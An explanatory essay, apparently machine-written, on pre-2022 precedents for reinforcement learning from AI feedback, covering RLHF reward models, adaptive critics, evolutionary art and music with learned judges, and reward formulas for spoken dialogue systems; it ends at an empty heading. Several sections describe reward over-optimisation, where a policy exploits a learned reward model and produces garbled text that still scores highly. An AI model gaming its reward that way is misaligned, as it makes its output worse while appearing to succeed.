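# Model judgments in place of human raters: the precedents before 2022 for reinforcement learning from AI feedback

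## What RLHF is, and what would count as a model replacing its raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a computer system when nobody can write down a formula for what it should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The rule by which the program chooses its actions is its policy. In a board game, the reward can come from the rules, which determine who has won, but no rule determines which of two summaries of a news story is better. RLHF derives the reward from people's opinions instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to "preference-based reinforcement learning", which two groups of researchers introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF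 came about ten years later, and the 2017 paper by Christiano and others that researchers often cite as the starting point used the older term.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts how the method became famous through ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. When RLHF trains such a model, the model is the policy, a whole response counts as a single action, and the reward arrives once, at the end of the response. Since 2022 developers have also used language models to supply the opinions, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Whether anyone did this earlier depends on what counts as a model replacing human raters, and deciding that requires a closer look at the loop.

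### The loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used three steps to train language models to summarise Reddit posts.

1. Collect comparisons. For each post the researchers gathered several summaries, some from versions of their model and one by the post's own author, and showed them in pairs to hired labellers, who picked the better of the two. Each choice is a preference label. The published dataset holds 64,832 of them.
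2. Fit a reward model. The researchers took a copy of a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which summary the labellers would pick.
3. Train the policy against the reward model. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a standard algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely.

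The new policy's summaries can then go back to the labellers, and the cycle starts again. In practice the team followed this schedule loosely, collecting labels and retraining as the project went along. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

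OpenAI later applied the recipe to requests of all kinds, producing InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

### From choices to a score

The second step needs a rule that turns choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, whose derivation Lambert sets out. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength *p*, a positive number, and that a judge picks item *i* over item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). If we write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, the probability becomes σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the reward model then means choosing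 its parameters so that the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. That is the same as making the following quantity, averaged over all the labelled pairs, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first summary 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeller chose the first summary, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the labeller chose the second, which the model gave only a 27% chance. The gradient on each score is also nearly three times as large in the second case.

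Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs until the human-written summaries averaged 0. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so a machine's label fits into it exactly as a person's does.

### The penalty for drifting

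In the third step the policy does not chase the reward model's score alone. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward for a post *x* and a summary *y*:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the policy in training gives the summary, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The team's main runs used a β of 0.05. If training has made a summary 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 10 and the penalty about 0.5. When two summaries' rewards differ by that much, the reward model predicts a 62 to 38 split in preferences between them.

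The researchers give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and its scores for text unlike those examples may mean very little. Training the policy is in effect a search for text that scores well, so it will find text that the reward model scores too highly.

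To measure this problem, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers rated them lower while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, higher predicted scores corresponded to worse summaries. For a post by a man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". This failure is called reward over-optimisation. Lambert regards it as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned approximation, and reports that the KL penalty was still the most popular safeguard in 2026.

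### Who does the rating in ordinary RLHF

People appear in the first step of the loop and then leave. In the third step the only rater is a model.

In a training run by Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model scored one million summaries, one per episode. The 64,832 human comparisons cover at most about 130,000 summaries, so the model scored nearly eight summaries for every one that a labeller had read for the training set. For *InstructGPT*, labellers ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 responses, which is similar to the 256,000 episodes in a reinforcement learning run. But most of the ranked responses came from earlier models that had only learned by imitation. No person scored the policy's responses as it learned from them, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the prompts for this final stage as a set "without any human labels".

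This is by design. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the system never has to wait for a human verdict, and they list learning from unlabelled episodes as an advantage of reward models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the term RLAIF, that the reward in earlier RLHF work "actually comes from an AI preference model".

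A reward model can stand in for human raters quite well. On news articles, which it had not been trained on, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9%. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version in 76.4% of cases, and the reward model scored it higher in only 62.6%.

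Before 2022, every RLHF system with a reward model already used a model to rate outputs in people's place. That fact alone is not very informative, so we also need to distinguish the models that replace raters by where their judgments come from.

### Fitted, borrowed and instructed judges

A **fitted judge** is a model trained on human ratings of the task at hand, which then rates outputs in the humans' place. Every reward model described so far is a fitted judge. Once trained on a fixed set of labels, it can score any number of outputs, but people still had to rate outputs of this kind first.

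A **borrowed judge** is a model trained on other data or for another purpose, whose scores serve as reward although no person rated the outputs. For example, an engineer could reward a text generator whenever a program trained to tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones classes its text as favourable. Nobody has judged the generator's text, even though people may well have labelled the film reviews. The risk is that the borrowed score measures something other than what the engineer wants. Stiennon and colleagues tested one such score, the probability that a purely imitative summariser assigns to a summary, though they did not train on it. On pairs of summaries from their larger RLHF policy, it matched the labellers' choice 47% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 62% for the fitted reward model. This shows that a model can be competent at a task and still judge it poorly,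 though one comparison is not enough to rule out borrowed judges in general.

An **instructed judge** is a general-purpose language model that is told in words what to look for and whose verdicts are used in training. This arrangement made news in 2022. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published on 15 December 2022, Bai and colleagues had a language model choose the less harmful response in each pair according to short written principles, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. They then fitted one reward model to the machine and human labels together and trained a chatbot against it in the usual way.

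That system substituted a model for human labellers in the first step of the loop. The second step still used a reward model, but it was trained partly on the other model's choices. An instructed judge can replace labellers before they start, whereas the fitted judge in ordinary RLHF takes over after they have finished.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the labelling must come from a model before training counts as RLAIF. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) calls training "truly RLAIF" when the reward model had learned from 97,706 machine-made comparisons and no human ones. When the researchers added an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, the paper calls the result a hybrid of RLHF and RLAIF. By that standard the system of December 2022 was a hybrid, a word Bai and colleagues use themselves. The wider meaning, in which a model makes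 some or all of the judgments, is more sensible for a history, because the narrow meaning would exclude the work that coined the term.

### Questions for each earlier case

Older systems rarely match the 2022 arrangement in every respect. The answers to six questions show which features each system shares with it, which a plain yes or no would hide.

- Is the judge learned? A fixed formula can supply a reward too. One such formula, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising for it stopped helping sooner, and at a lower quality, than optimising for their reward models. A formula of this sort automates a measurement without learning anything about judgment.
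- Did people rate these outputs? If they did, the judge is fitted. If they did not, it is borrowed or instructed.
- Does the verdict train a generator, or only measure one? A score that merely ranks finished systems changes none of them. Once a generator learns from the score, every flaw in the judge becomes something to exploit.
- Does the loop repeat? Fresh judgments on the current policy's outputs can correct a judge that has drifted out of its depth. A judge that its makers fit once and then leave alone has no such correction.
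- Is the criterion written in words? The Reddit labellers had written guidance, which put faithfulness to the essence of a post above matters of style. The reward model never received that text and had to recover the standard from the choices. An instructed judge reads the guidance itself, so changing the standard means editing a sentence. Bai and colleagues name this among their motives, since a new objective no longer requires a new round of human labels.
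- Is the judge a general-purpose model? A reward model for summaries may start out as a general language model, but after fitting it does one job. A judge that can take up a new task from a description alone is a different sort of tool.

The Reddit summariser gives mixed answers to these questions. Its judge was learned, people rated the kind of output it judged, its verdicts were used to train a generator, and the loop repeated, though untidily. But the judge took no written criterion and worked for only one task.

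### Precedents and ancestors

An early system can score well on all six questions and still have had no effect on what came later. A **precedent** is an earlier work that did the same thing in the relevant respects, whether or not later authors knew of it. An **ancestor** is an earlier work that demonstrably influenced the later one. Comparing the two systems is enough to establish a precedent, but ancestry needs a documented link, such as a citation at the relevant point, a shared author or an explicit acknowledgement.

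The papers on RLHF contain clear examples of ancestry. Stiennon and colleagues credit earlier work on dialogue for their drift penalty and research on ranking search results for their way of fitting rewards, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that its method follows theirs. By contrast, the two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 did so independently, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Neither was therefore the other's ancestor, however similar their ideas. If one had published five years earlier, still without influencing the other, its work would have been only a precedent. Researchers forget where they met an idea, or absorb it from colleagues, so a missing citation leaves influence unproven without ruling it out.

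## Learned critics, and neural networks that stood in for judges of art and music, 1959–2005

Programs learned to score their own situation long before reward models existed, and the best-known early one played checkers. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, using a weighted sum of board features such as the difference in pieces between the two sides. The program then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move, to get a better-informed score for the current position.

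The program learned by comparing the two kinds of score. At every turn it saved the score that its formula gave the board, and at its next turn it compared that score with the backed-up score for the new position. If the new score was higher, the formula had presumably scored the earlier position too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised that score and less to those that had lowered it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. Samuel saw that this was nearly circular, because the program used the formula itself to judge how to improve the formula. Looking ahead partly made up for this, since a crude formula does less harm when the program applies it several moves further on. Over a first series of 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to that of "a better-than-average player".

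Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, gave the idea a form that reinforcement learning still uses. Their system had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. By then the system had made many pushes, any of which might have been the mistake. So they used two learning elements. The actor chose the pushes, and the adaptive critic learned to predict how well things would go from each situation. The critic's predictions gave the actor something to learn from at every moment.

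Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, sets out the arithmetic. The value of a situation is the sum of all the rewards that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Everything after the first term is just γ times the value of the next situation. If the critic's estimates are right, then V(s) equals r + γV(s′), where s is the present situation, s′ the next one and r the reward received on the way. If they are wrong, the gap between the two sides is the critic's error:

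δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose that failure brings a reward of −1, everything else brings 0, and γ is 0.9. The critic estimates the value of the present situation at −0.2. After a push the pole tilts further, and the critic estimates the value of the new situation at −0.6. The error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.2, or −0.34. Although the pole is still up and the environment has supplied no reward, this negative error makes the actor less likely to repeat that push in the same situation. The same error also lowers the critic's first estimate, which was too high.

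### Whether a critic is already AI feedback

The adaptive critic arguably counts as AI feedback, because the actor learns from a number that a learned model produces. Barto writes that reinforcement learning "also includes learning to improve evaluative feedback". If AI feedback means any feedback computed by something that has itself learned, it dates from 1983 at the latest, and arguably from 1959, since Barto names Samuel's technique as a precursor of the adaptive critic.

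The problem with this reading is that the adaptive critic doesn't set the standard for what is rewarded. Barto distinguishes a fixed critic, which supplies the primary reward, from an adaptive critic, which only predicts the discounted sum of the rewards the fixed critic will supply. These predictions make a distant reward useful sooner. But if the fixed critic always gave 0, the correct prediction would be 0 everywhere, and the adaptive critic would provide no useful training signal.

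Samuel's program also depended on a fixed goal. It found most of its weights by itself, but Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He regarded that sign as one of the instructions that defined the task. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away. He used expert opinion mainly as a check. The program could follow recorded games and calculate how well its preferred moves agreed with those that checker masters thought best, but Samuel gave the masters' choices no weight in the learning.

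Neither system replaced a human rater with a model, because neither had a human rater to replace. In RLHF, the reward model supplies the reward *r*, as the fixed critic does in Barto's system. PPO, the algorithm used in the summarisation work, normally also trains an adaptive critic to predict the reward model's rewards. A typical run therefore contains both, but if the adaptive critic counted as AI feedback, almost every actor-critic program since 1983 would count as RLAIF. The relevant precedents are systems in which the reward was originally a person's opinion.

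### Breeding pictures by eye

Those systems came from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled loosely on natural selection. The program gives each candidate solution in a population a fitness score, lets the high scorers reproduce with random changes, and repeats the process for many generations. A formula usually determines the score, but Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, let a person supply it.

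Each of Sims's images was a mathematical expression that computed a colour for every point from its coordinates. The computer displayed a grid of images, the user picked the ones they liked without having to understand the expressions behind them, and the computer bred the next grid from those expressions. A mutation might replace an absolute value with a cosine, or wrap the whole expression in a new function. The computer could also combine two chosen images by replacing part of one expression with part of the other. It made one selection itself, estimating how long each expression would take to draw and discarding the slow ones before anyone saw them.

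The method suited other things that people can recognise but not define. In the Faceprints system, also from 1991, a witness to a crime scored computer-generated faces from one set to the next on a ten-point scale for resemblance to the culprit, and the system used the scores to evolve the next set. The University of Illinois' patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing* gives this example and describes the method's usual problems. Even a moderately sized problem may need a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations, but users tire within an hour or two, or sooner. They then contradict themselves or stop before a good solution has appeared. Even alert users may change their minds about what they are looking for.

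In *Partially Interactive Evolutionary Artists*, Machado, Cardoso and colleagues call user fatigue "probably the most pressing problem" in interactive evolution. It is worse in music than in pictures, because a user can take in a grid of twenty images at a glance but has to hear twenty tunes one after another.

The obvious remedy was to record the user's judgments, fit a model to them and use that model, a fitted judge, for further judgments.

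### A network trained on one user's choices

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem took up this remedy two years after Sims's paper, in *Simulating User's Preferences* (1993), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University. The journal version, *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images* (1994), describes the aim as learning a user's preferences and then using them to evolve images like those from the user's own sessions. A person first used an interactive system in the ordinary way. A neural network then learned from the record of that session, and its output replaced the person's choices as the fitness score.

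Baluja and colleagues tried five network architectures and reported both successes and shortcomings. In *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, Norton, Heath and Ventura later described the outcome as "minimal success" and traced the difficulty to the data. The network received every pixel of each image as a separate input, and it had few examples to learn from. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels would have 10,000 inputs, while a person who picks a few favourites per generation and tires after an hour or two produces perhaps a few hundred examples. With so many inputs and so few examples, a network can reproduce the user's past choices by relying on accidental patterns that don't help it judge the next image. If that was the main problem, changing the architecture could bring only limited improvement.

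The labels also had a weakness. As Norton and colleagues describe the procedure, every image the user selected counted as a positive example, regardless of the other images in its grid. The best image from a dull generation therefore got the same label as the best from a brilliant one, and the training data did not show that the first might have lost badly to the second. A modern preference label avoids this by recording which alternative the winner was chosen over.

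Baluja and colleagues suggested feeding the network a few well-chosen features of each image instead of its pixels, and later systems did. Norton and colleagues describe a 2007 system in which Machado and two co-authors trained a network on such features to distinguish their program's images from paintings by renowned artists. The program then evolved images that the network would not classify as the program's own. Machado and his co-authors added the rejected images to the training set and repeated the process twelve times. No person rated the images, and the network worked much like the discriminators that later supplied rewards for text generators.

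Norton and colleagues' program, DARCI, took a step towards judges that work from a description. Visitors to a website labelled images with adjectives, and DARCI trained a separate small network for each of 211 adjective meanings, using about 33 positive examples on average. A user could then give it a picture and a list of adjectives, and it would evolve a version of the picture that the matching networks scored highly. The user could only choose adjectives for which DARCI already had a network. Those networks supplied half of the fitness score. The other half came from a formula that penalised any image too close to the original or too far from it. The penalty for being too far from the original serves a similar purpose to the drift penalty in RLHF.

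### Critics for jazz

A neural network was judging music by 1995. Lee Spector and Adam Alpern of Hampshire College wanted to evolve programs that could trade phrases with a jazz player. Given a short melody, the "call", the program would return another, the "response". Spector and Alpern first scored the responses with rules from jazz method books, such as balancing novelty in pitch and rhythm. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure* (1995), they replaced the rules with a neural network that had 192 inputs, 96 units in its middle layer and 2 outputs. Spector says that its training data was "a small set of Charlie Parker melodies".

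Nobody rated the evolving programs' responses. The network's standard came from the work of an acknowledged master. Spector and Alpern kept the critic and the collection of valued works separate from the system that built the artist, so that other users could replace both to suit their own tastes. RLHF relies on the same idea, that one training procedure can work with any judge.

The programs earned high scores, but Spector and Alpern did not find the music artistically appealing. The same had happened with their hand-written rules. A network can learn some regularities of Parker's melodies and miss others, and evolution then favours programs whose music has the learned regularities, whether or not it has the others. Spector and Alpern next tried a hybrid critic that combined a network with hand-written rules.

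Work on John Biles's GenJam came closer to the reward model. GenJam was a genetic algorithm that imitated a novice jazz player learning to improvise, and a human mentor listened to its phrases and rated them. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) tried to relieve the mentor of this work in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA* (interactive genetic algorithm). They fitted a cascade-correlation network, which adds units one at a time as it learns, to data from populations of musical ideas that human mentors had already trained. The attempt failed, and they ended the paper by discussing why and what other approaches might work. By 1996, researchers had tried at least twice to fit a model that could stand in for a human judge, and it had worked badly both times.

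### The auto rater

The most successful of the musical judges was a project Brad Johanson started in 1997 as part of a master's degree at the University of Birmingham, supervised by Riccardo Poli. *GP Music System Page*, by Johanson, describes the project's second stage as training neural networks on human ratings so that they could rate sequences "instead of the human". *GP-Music* (Johanson and Poli, 1998) called the network an auto rater.

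The tunes were short melodies built by small programs, which combined notes and rests with operations such as playing a phrase twice or reversing it. A user gave each tune a score from 1 to 100. Arnold reports in *GP-Music*, a 2012–13 seminar talk on the paper at TU Darmstadt, that Johanson and Poli also tried an interface with two tunes at a time. The user said whether one was better or much better, or called it a draw, and the program calculated the scores from the answers. Comparing tunes directly added some suspense, but it took far too long because every tune had to be compared with every other. A generation of 20 would need 190 comparisons instead of 20 ratings.

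To build the auto rater, Johanson and Poli collected 200 more ratings and used half to train the network and half to test it. The network took in one number per note or rest, and each layer applied the same few weights at every position along the tune, as a convolutional network does today. This let it handle tunes of any length and meant it had few weights to learn, which eased the problem Baluja and colleagues had with pixels. Its average error on the 100 test ratings was 7.16 points, which Johanson and Poli considered a success.

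That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the ratings were spread. If a user's scores were spread evenly between 40 and 60, a rater that always answered 50 would be off by only about 5 points on average, but it would be useless for choosing between tunes. The test ratings also came from the same series as the training ratings, so they could not show how the network would score the tunes that evolution would find once its scores guided the search.

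When a person rated the tunes, a run covered 20 tunes in each of 10 generations, or 200 ratings. With the auto rater, runs went up to 500 tunes in each of 50 generations, or 25,000 ratings. Most of each new generation was unchanged copies of good tunes, so in both cases there were fewer different tunes than ratings. The network had learned from 100 human ratings, so in the largest runs it produced 250 ratings for each human one. In the Reddit summarisation work, the reward model scored only about eight summaries for each one that a labeller had read.

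Despite the extra searching, Johanson and Poli found the best tunes from the auto rater runs pleasant, but generally not as nice as those from the runs with a user. Arnold adds that the quality varied a good deal and that longer runs were not consistently better. This looks like reward over-optimisation, but the network may simply have been a mediocre judge from the start, which would give mediocre tunes at any length of run. Neither Johanson and Poli nor Arnold tracks how far the network's scores diverged from a listener's opinion as the search went on, which the OpenAI team measured for summaries in 2020.

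Spector and Alpern combined this kind of evolution with a neural network three years before Johanson and Poli did, though Arnold credits the later paper with being the first. Johanson and Poli added a network that, like a reward model, learned from ratings of the system's own output, took over from the rater and ran for far longer than the rater could have.

### From pairwise choices to a synthetic fitness

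Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, came closer still, because they started from comparisons. The University of Illinois patent sets out the method in detail. It runs in a loop:

1. The program shows the user two candidates at a time. The user picks the better one or declares a tie.
2. Each choice becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser. Together the arrows form a partial order: they rank some pairs of candidates but not all.
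3. The program turns this into a complete order. For each candidate it counts how many others it can reach by following the arrows forwards, and how many can reach it.
4. It fits a support vector machine to the ranks. In this use, the machine is a method for fitting a function to examples while ignoring errors smaller than a set margin. The fitted function is the "synthetic fitness", and it can score candidates that the user has never seen.
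5. The program searches for candidates with a high synthetic fitness, mixes them with earlier ones and shows them to the user, which leads back to the first step.

Suppose the user prefers A to B, C to D, and then A to C. Counting indirect preferences, A ranks above three others and below none, C above one and below one, B above none and below one, and D above none and below two. A simple score subtracts the second count from the first, which gives 3 for A, 0 for C, −1 for B and −2 for D. Three answers are therefore enough to rank all six pairs. The user supplied three of them, and a fourth, A over D, follows by logic. The other two, C over B and B over D, are guesses. D scores lower than B because B lost only to A, the strongest candidate, while D lost to C, which had itself lost to A.

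The fitted function has to preserve the user's ranking of the candidates and extrapolate beyond them. Extrapolation rules out the otherwise natural method of scoring a new candidate by averaging the scores of its nearest known neighbours. Such an average can never exceed the highest score already recorded, so it could not guide a search towards anything better than what the user had already seen.

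Most of this procedure corresponds directly to the RLHF loop. The first step collects preference labels. The second and third turn choices into numbers, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The fourth fits a reward model, and the fifth optimises against it and sends the results back to the user for new labels. This return to the user is a fixed part of the procedure, whereas the OpenAI team collected new labels on a looser schedule.

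The two methods handle contradictions differently. If a user prefers A to B, B to C, and later C to A, the Bradley-Terry loss treats each choice as partly a matter of chance, so the three answers pull the scores closer together. In the graph, the arrows now form a circle, and no ranking can satisfy them all. The Illinois method deletes the oldest arrow in the circle, which in effect gives the most weight to the user's latest opinion. It also uses such circles as a sign that the user may be getting tired and as a measure of how reliable the session is. A reward model trained on thousands of pooled comparisons normally averages over that information.

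The test in the patent has little to do with taste. One user, who had no experience of evolutionary methods and was not told the underlying problem, worked on OneMax, in which the best solution is a string made up entirely of ones. The strings had between 4 and 32 digits, and the user completed ten runs at each length. The patent reports three to seven times fewer evaluations, but the comparison was with a theoretical model of an ordinary interactive algorithm, and nobody did the same work without the synthetic fitness. OneMax also suits the method unusually well, because each digit adds to the quality separately and a simple weighted sum can represent the right answer exactly. Such a sum is unlikely to represent a taste in pictures or tunes exactly.

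### How far the resemblance goes

The clearest technical difference from RLHF is that these systems used evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Evolution keeps a set of finished candidates and discards the poor ones, while reinforcement learning adjusts a single policy. In practice, the difference is less clear. The search in the Illinois method's fifth step used a compact genetic algorithm, which stores a probability for each digit instead of a population of candidates. The probabilities start at one half. The algorithm draws two candidates and moves the probabilities slightly towards the one that scores higher. This is very similar to training a policy, because it shifts a distribution over outputs towards those that a learned judge scores higher.

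What a run produces probably matters more than the name of the algorithm. Sims's users ended up with a picture and Johanson's with a tune, and anyone who wanted another had to start a new run. RLHF produces a model that can respond to requests nobody made during training. Spector and Alpern's system is the clearest exception among the early cases, because it evolved programs that could answer a new musical call. Those programs were something like a policy, which Johanson and Poli's system lacked, but Spector and Alpern borrowed their judge, whereas Johanson and Poli fitted one.

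The judges were also tiny. If every unit in Spector and Alpern's network connected to every unit in the next layer, it had about 18,600 connections, against 1.3 billion parameters in the smaller of OpenAI's summarisers. Their lack of prior training was perhaps a greater handicap than their size. The auto rater had to learn about music entirely from 100 ratings, whereas OpenAI's reward model started as a language model that could already summarise and needed the labels only to learn which summaries people liked.

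Finally, most of these judges learned one person's taste. This suited their purpose, since a picture bred by a user only had to please that user, but it limited the data to what one person could produce before tiring. Pooling several people's ratings is difficult when their tastes differ. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* compares ways of predicting users' scores for designs of a microscopic vibrating part. Four hand-written rules predicted a user's score correctly 77% of the time on average, which cut human effort by about half. Four kinds of learned model, including a support vector machine, did well in validation but could not match the rules on the users' test data, because the users scored the designs so differently from one another.

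## Predicted user satisfaction as the reward in spoken dialogue systems, 1997–2016

Spoken dialogue systems are programs that hold a conversation by voice to complete a task, such as finding a train or reading out a caller's email. They ran as telephone services, so hundreds of callers could each rate a call or two, which avoided the shortage of ratings that had limited the evolutionary artists. By the late 1990s researchers could build such systems but had trouble telling which of two designs was better. A system that double-checks everything it hears makes fewer mistakes but takes longer, and nobody knew how many extra questions callers would tolerate to get a correct answer.

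### Predicting satisfaction from the call log

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed using callers' own ratings to judge how well a spoken dialogue system performs.

1. People call the system to carry out set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan.
2. After each call they fill in a survey, which yields a user satisfaction score.
3. The researchers measure what happened in the call, including whether the right information changed hands, how many utterances it took and how many of those went on repairing misunderstandings.
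4. A linear regression finds the weights with which these measures best predict the satisfaction scores.

The measures come in different units, so the method first converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a call is above or below the average. The size of each weight then shows how much its measure contributes to the prediction.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for two timetable systems with eight callers each. System A asked callers to confirm each item separately, while system B slipped its confirmation into the next question. The regression gave this formula:

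Performance = 0.40 × (task success) − 0.78 × (repair utterances)

System A got the information right more often, but its calls needed an average of 27 repair utterances, compared with about 10 for system B. B therefore scored higher on the formula, averaging 0.44 against −0.44 for A, though with so few callers the difference was only a trend. The total number of utterances was left out of the formula because it rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs.

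*PARADISE* was a method for evaluating dialogue systems and was not used to train them. But Walker and colleagues noted that once the weights are known, satisfaction ratings "no longer need to be collected", since the formula can predict them. The formula is therefore a very simple judge fitted to user ratings. They also warned against applying a formula from one system or task to another without checking which factors carry over.

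### ELVIS and its reward

A year later, Walker, Fromer and Narayanan used the formula as a reward in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* to train ELVIS (EmaiL Voice Interactive System), which read people their email over the telephone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) reported a later version of the experiment and tested the result on new callers.

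ELVIS had three kinds of choice to make. It could lead callers through the options one question at a time (system initiative) or wait for them to say what they wanted (mixed initiative). It had three ways to summarise a folder, and three ways to respond when a request matched several messages. During training it chose at random. The 73 participants made three calls each, 219 in all, and after each call they answered survey questions such as whether ELVIS had understood them. The answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression produced this formula:

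Performance = 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection%

- Comp is 1 if the caller reported completing the task and 0 if not.
- MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's meaning the system caught. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so a system that caught only "read" would get half marks for that utterance.
- BargeIn% is the number of times the caller interrupted, divided by the number of utterances in the call.
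- Rejection% is the corresponding figure for the times ELVIS replied that it had not understood.

All four measures are z-scores. A call with recognition one standard deviation above average, and average on the other three measures, scores 0.54. A one-standard-deviation rise in reported completion adds half as much.

The positive weight on rejections is surprising, because people don't enjoy hearing that the system has not understood them. Walker does not explain it, but the recognition score already takes rejections into account. The weight on rejections therefore reflects differences between calls with equally good recognition, and in those calls people may prefer "I didn't understand" to a wrong guess. The weight describes only a correlation in past calls, so it does not show that a system would please people more if it learned to reject more of what they said.

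The formula accounted for 39% of the variance in callers' satisfaction, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62 between predicted and actual scores. It accounted for 38% on calls held out from the fitting, so it was not merely overfitted. But most of the variation in satisfaction came from things the formula did not capture.

Walker then calculated the formula's value for every training call and made it the reward for the call's final state, with a reward of 0 at every earlier point. A standard algorithm carried these values backwards to the moments at which ELVIS had made its choices:

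U(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max U(a′, s′)

The utility *U* of using strategy *a* in state *s* is the average value of the states *s*′ that may come next, weighted by how often each one followed in the logs. A state's value is the utility of the best strategy available in it. If a strategy led to calls worth 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in the rest, its utility would be 0.1. The resulting policy was to lead the caller, start reading the first matching message at once, and usually summarise by sender or by subject, depending on context.

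Callers could complete the tasks with any of the strategies, so, as Walker points out, learning from task completion alone would have shown no difference between them. The satisfaction formula could still distinguish them.

### How much the ELVIS test proves

Six new people made a total of 18 calls to the trained system. Their mean satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = .047).

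The comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the training calls included every bad choice that ELVIS had made at random. Training calls with system initiative already averaged 28.9, so fixing that choice accounts for 1.4 of the 4.2 points gained. The terms of the formula also changed less than one would expect. Recognition, which had the largest weight, was practically unchanged (0.81 against 0.82), and the new callers interrupted about twice as often as the old ones, which lowers the predicted score. Only reported completion clearly improved, from 0.85 to 0.94. Either the new policy pleased callers in ways that the formula barely captured, or these six callers were easier to please. Walker presents the experiment as a feasibility test and acknowledges that ordinary experiments could perhaps have compared so few strategies.

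In a footnote, Walker repeats the point from *PARADISE* that satisfaction reports become unnecessary once the formula exists, and adds that fully automatic measures might one day supply the reward. In ELVIS, callers still had to report whether they had completed the task, and someone had to compare recordings with the system's logs by hand to work out the recognition score. The formula condensed the callers' ratings into a cleaner signal, but it did not replace any surveys in this experiment, because Walker applied it to the same calls she had derived it from, all of which had included the survey.

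### Simulated users

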